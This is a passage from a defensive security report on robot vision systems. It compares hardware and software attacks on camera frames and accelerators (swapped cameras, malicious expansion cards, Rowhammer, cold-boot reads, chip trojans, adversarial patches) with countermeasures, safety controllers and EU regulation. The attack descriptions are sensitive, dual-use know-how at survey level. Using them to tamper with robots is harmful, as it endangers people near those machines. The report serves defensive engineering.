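| Swapped camera, or a board on its cable | Minutes with the case open | Low | Complete | Moderate |
| Malicious card in an expansion port | Minutes at the port | Low to moderate | Complete if the IOMMU is off | Moderate |
| Rowhammer | A program on the robot | Little money, but hours of preparation | Almost none | Moderate, through crashes and error counts |
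| Interposer on soldered memory | Hours in a workshop | Unknown | Old frames at best | High, because crashes are likely |
| Tampered memory controller | The chip's design | Very high | A patch in a blanked-out band | Very low |

The builder of any of the three robots considered here should defend against malware first. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker with full administrator rights on the main processor may be able to reach the data that processor sends to an accelerator without attacking any hardware. Some robots have already had flaws that give attackers such rights. VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain* describes UniPwn, a set of Bluetooth flaws in four-legged and humanoid robots that researchers disclosed in September 2025. The flaws gave an attacker full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. VicOne sells security products, so it benefits from making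 the threat sound serious, but exploiting these flaws took none of the equipment that physical tampering with memory requires.

Strangers can't easily reach a warehouse vehicle on a guarded site, so the most likely attacker comes in over the network. Many such vehicles take orders from a shared server, and malware there could affect the whole fleet. The next most likely attacker is someone with a reason to be on site, such as a maintenance contractor, who could swap a camera or fit a malicious card in minutes. Rowhammer is a greater concern on the server than on the vehicles, since Arnold's thesis showed that bit flips on a shared server can change a robot's speed. An interposer makes little sense here, because a worker with the hours alone beside a vehicle needed to fit one could damage its brakes instead.

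Anyone on the pavement can reach a delivery robot, and the most likely interference with a single robot is an object or a light in front of its camera. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks of this kind. In one, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier identified it as an 80 km/h sign. In another, patches on a sign misled the classifier only at night, when headlights lit them up. A thief who takes the robot away would have time to swap the camera or insert a card before returning it. The theft should leave a gap in the robot's location records, so the operator should inspect any robot that has gone missing before using it again.

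Someone who captures a drone has unlimited time with it, but gains little by altering its frames, because it no longer flies for its owner. The attacker is more likely to copy the network's weights and any secret keys, then use them against the rest of the fleet. With the weights, the attacker could compute an adversarial patch and place it on the ground. Some of this data may still be in memory after a crash. Lee and colleagues describe cold-boot attacks, which work because DRAM keeps its contents briefly after losing power. The attacker restarts the computer in an abnormal way, or moves the memory to another machine, and reads what is left.

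If the owner gets the drone back, replacing its computer is safer than inspecting it. A military drone is the most plausible target for a tampered chip, because a hostile state might have the money and patience to corrupt a supplier years in advance.

### The order of measures

The table lists the measures in rough order of value for cost.

| Measure | Main cost | Warehouse vehicle | Delivery robot | Drone |
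|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure settings | Engineering time | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Separate safety controller | Extra hardware and testing | Essential | Essential | Essential, with a safe way to land |
| Soldered memory | Harder repairs | Useful | Important | Important |
| Tamper detection | A few parts and some false alarms | Useful | Important | Essential |
| Authenticated camera frames | Matching sensor and processor | Optional | Important | Useful |
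| Cryptographic tags on frames in memory | A different processor | Rarely worthwhile | Rarely worthwhile | Mainly for military use |
| Checks on purchased chip designs | Specialists and access to the design | Ask the supplier | Ask the supplier | Worthwhile for military use |

Secure boot is the first setting the builder should turn on. It makes the processor check a digital signature on each piece of software before starting it, so an attacker can't permanently install a modified camera driver. Secure boot doesn't stop malware that exploits a flaw in signed software, and it can't detect a changed frame. It also depends on well-protected keys. The robots affected by UniPwn had encryption keys written into their software, which let attackers decrypt their traffic. The builder should give every robot its own secret keys, so that one captured machine doesn't expose the others.

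The builder should turn on the IOMMU from start-up and set it to restrict each peripheral to its own buffers. To test this, the builder can connect a device to the finished robot and have it try to read memory outside its permitted region. The builder should also disable or lock debug ports, which let engineers stop the processor and read or write memory directly, before a robot leaves the factory. It is safest to leave expansion slots off the board. If the robot needs a slot for its Wi-Fi card, the software can reject unexpected devices, but a malicious card could imitate the expected one.

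Page merging, which Arnold used to change a victim program's data, should be off for every program that affects movement. Linux leaves it off by default, but software that runs several virtual machines on one computer may turn it on. The only drawback of switching it off is some extra memory use. ECC should be on wherever the board supports it, and the robot should report a sudden rise in repaired errors.

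These settings give no protection against a tampered controller and little against an interposer. Soldered memory helps against an interposer, and memory inside the processor's package is better. Lee and colleagues explain that memory-bus tampering doesn't apply to in-package memory, and that some GPU security studies trust it as much as the chip itself. But a memory fault then means replacing the whole package.

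Tamper detection can be as simple as a numbered seal or a switch that registers when someone opens the case. With a small battery, the switch can also erase the robot's keys while the main power is off. This suits a drone, because its keys are worth more to an attacker than the machine. On a delivery robot, a jolt from a kerb could set off the switch, so it might be better for the robot to record the event and stop driving until someone has inspected it.

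A builder can often add two checks to existing robots: comparing the camera with another sensor, and sending test images through the neural network. Both need less new hardware than authenticated frames, which a builder would normally introduce with the next hardware version. Authenticated frames are most useful on the delivery robot, because they expose a swapped camera. Tags on frames in memory come later because no common robot board appears to offer them.

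### Looking for trojans in purchased designs

A robot builder rarely sees the designs inside a chip and usually has to ask the chip maker how it checked them. A rare trigger weakens all four main checking methods when no one has a trusted chip for comparison.

Simulation means running a software model of the circuit on many inputs and checking for wrong outputs. Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, put five trojans into a small circuit that recognises handwritten digits. On average, the trojans increased its area by 0.4% and its power use by 0.33%, and added no delay. Each activated only after a particular sequence of inputs followed by a set number of clock cycles. Seven days of simulation with randomly chosen images did not activate any of them. When the researchers activated them deliberately, the most harmful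 one cut accuracy from 99.64% to 6.32%. Another leaked the network's weights without affecting accuracy, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed it even while it was active.

At the 0.02% false-trigger rate that Hu, Zhao and colleagues found with one reference fragment, a test with 15,000 photographs would activate their memory trojan with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

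With two fragments, testing 1.28 million photographs wasn't enough. Few companies could test that many images before manufacture, because simulating a chip in detail is far slower than running the chip itself.

Formal verification checks mathematically whether any possible input could make the circuit break a given rule, so it doesn't depend on finding the trigger by chance. One of Chen and colleagues' rules was that data must not reach the convolution circuit by a path that bypasses the on-chip memory. A commercial tool found all five trojans, in 0.3 seconds on average, and displayed the illegal path in each case.

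This result probably makes detection look easier than it is. The circuit was small, and the same researchers wrote the trojans and the rules, so they knew what to look for. For a memory controller, a suitable rule might be that every value sent to the accelerator must equal the value last written to that address. Both payloads of the memory trojan would break this rule. A rule about paths alone could catch the patch, which comes from a separate store, but might miss the zeroes, which need no store. However, the full rule is much harder to write and check for a real controller, which also reorders requests, scrambles data and corrects errors. For large circuits, tools often examine only a limited number of clock cycles, so they miss a trojan that activates later. The tool also needs a readable version of the design, which suppliers often keep secret.

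Side-channel comparison compares a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions with those of a trusted chip. An increase of 0.33% is hard to distinguish from the normal differences between chips, and the memory trojan would take up a much smaller share of a complete robot processor than these trojans did of their small circuit. If the trojan came with a purchased design, every chip made from that design contains it, so there is no clean chip to compare against.

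Inspectors can also remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph them. Lee and colleagues report that people have recovered entire designs this way. The process destroys the sample, but it can reveal a circuit that a dishonest factory added, because the photographs won't match the design files. This comparison won't reveal a trojan that was already in those files.

For most builders, the money is better spent on a robot that stays safe when its vision is wrong.

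### Limiting the harm

A separate safety controller is a small computer with its own memory that can cut power to the motors. It measures speed directly from the wheels and reads its own distance sensor, so none of its data pass through the main DRAM. It enforces a few fixed limits that the main computer can't change, and it doesn't need to understand the scene to do this. The industrial-robot standard ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) covers functions of this kind, including speed-limit monitoring, protective stops, and limits on power and force.

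The right speed limit depends on how far the distance sensor can see. A robot that moves at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², it needs about 1.05 m at 1.5 m/s, but only 18 cm at 0.5 m/s. At the lower speed it also has a ninth of the energy in a collision. The controller could allow the higher speed when the sensor shows a clear path and enforce the lower one near people. The sensor must be independent of the camera. In the OpenPilot simulations, emergency braking that used the same altered frames prevented no additional collisions.

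The robot should also stop when its sensors disagree in several frames in a row. If the camera and the distance sensor falsely disagree in 1% of frames, a robot that stopped at every disagreement would stop about every three seconds at 30 frames a second. If it waited for three disagreements in a row, and the errors were independent, false stops would occur about every nine hours. Real errors tend to come in groups, for instance when the sun shines into the camera, so false stops would be more frequent than this. Waiting delays the stop by 0.1 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 15 cm.

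The three robots need different safe stops. A warehouse vehicle can usually brake where it is. A delivery robot halfway across a road should first drive slowly to the kerb, guided by its distance sensor. A drone needs a way to hover or land without the suspect camera, because it can't just cut its motors. An attacker could also trigger these stops just to disrupt a fleet, so the operator needs to know why each one happened.

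Ordinary video wouldn't show the memory trojan's changes, so the robot's log should come from the accelerator's own copy of its input. At 224×224 pixels and one byte per colour, this input takes up 4.5 MB a second, or 16 GB an hour. A robot could keep the last minute, about 270 MB, and save it permanently after a collision or an emergency stop. The rest of the time, it could keep only a 32-byte cryptographic checksum of each frame, which would take up about 30 GB in a year of continuous running. Investigators could compare a checksum with any frame they still have, but couldn't reconstruct a missing frame from it. The accelerator would also have to sign the log before it leaves the chip, or the trojan could alter the log too. Many existing accelerators probably can't do this, so a builder should ask about it when choosing the next one.

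### What the law and standards require

Two European laws and two sets of international standards are relevant. The standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them.

| Rule | Date | Warehouse vehicle | Delivery robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Covered | Probably covered | Covered unless certified under aviation law or made only for defence |
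| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published in February 2025 | Only an arm mounted on it | Not covered | Not covered |
| IEC 62443-4-2 | In use, with a European amendment in draft | Can be applied | Can be applied | Can be applied |

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products that connect to a device or network, comes closest to requiring memory integrity. Products must protect the integrity of "stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data" against unauthorised changes and report corruption. A camera frame in DRAM counts as stored data. But the duty depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and the Act doesn't prescribe tags or any other protection for DRAM. A manufacturer could probably justify leaving frames untagged if a separate controller kept the robot safe. An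 open expansion port would be harder to justify, because the Act also requires secure default settings and limits on external interfaces. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Manufacturers must already report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. This duty covers products already on the market. The other requirements will apply to a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* lists more of the supporting standards as due on 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the deadline.

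The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*). It excludes aircraft and machines designed for military or police use. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and this rule applies to a malicious card. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of changes to its software.

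A frame in memory is arguably safety-critical data if the network uses it to decide when to brake for a person. It matters much less to compliance if a separate controller makes that decision with its own sensor. The regulation also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts". Plugging a card into an open slot seems foreseeable, but tampering with the memory controller may not be, because there is no known case of it in a robot.

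Manufacturers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can act autonomously will also have to enable the recording of data about software-based safety decisions and keep the data for a year. It is debatable whether this includes a robot whose network stays fixed after training, and the regulation doesn't mention camera frames. Records of safety-software versions and interventions must be kept for five years.

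A more detailed standard for these rules, EN 50742, isn't finished. The December 2025 draft, CENELEC's *prEN 50742* (2025), covers data, software and data-transmitting hardware that could affect safety. The final draft had gone to a vote by 5 October 2026, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, by the consultancy IBF Solutions. The consultancy explains that a machine must enter a safe state if it detects corrupted data in its safety controls. A broken seal can serve as evidence of tampering where electronic records aren't practical. These measures concern communications, software and settings, and neither the draft's table of contents nor the consultancy's summary mentions DRAM.

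Another change, due by 2 August 2028, moves the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in machinery into the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). The AI Act's cybersecurity rules mention inputs designed to make a model fail, so the new text may address adversarial images more directly.

ISO 10218 offers less help with these three robots. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but only as far as it affects the safety of industrial robots. ISO excludes airborne and military robots, and service robots that the public can approach. The scope of Part 2 also excludes the movement of driverless trucks and mobile platforms, so for a warehouse vehicle with an arm, the standard covers the arm but not the driving.

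IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, and EN 50742 accepts it as an alternative way to comply. Part 4-2 sets requirements for components. For embedded devices, the ISA Security Compliance Institute (2019) lists requirements on test ports, updates, tamper resistance and detection, trusted keys, and the integrity of the boot process. These match much of the builder's list of settings. According to IriusRisk, the boot requirement is to verify firmware, software and configuration data before use. This check can't protect a camera frame, which doesn't exist until the robot is running. A draft European amendment, ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would change the clauses on tamper resistance and boot integrity.
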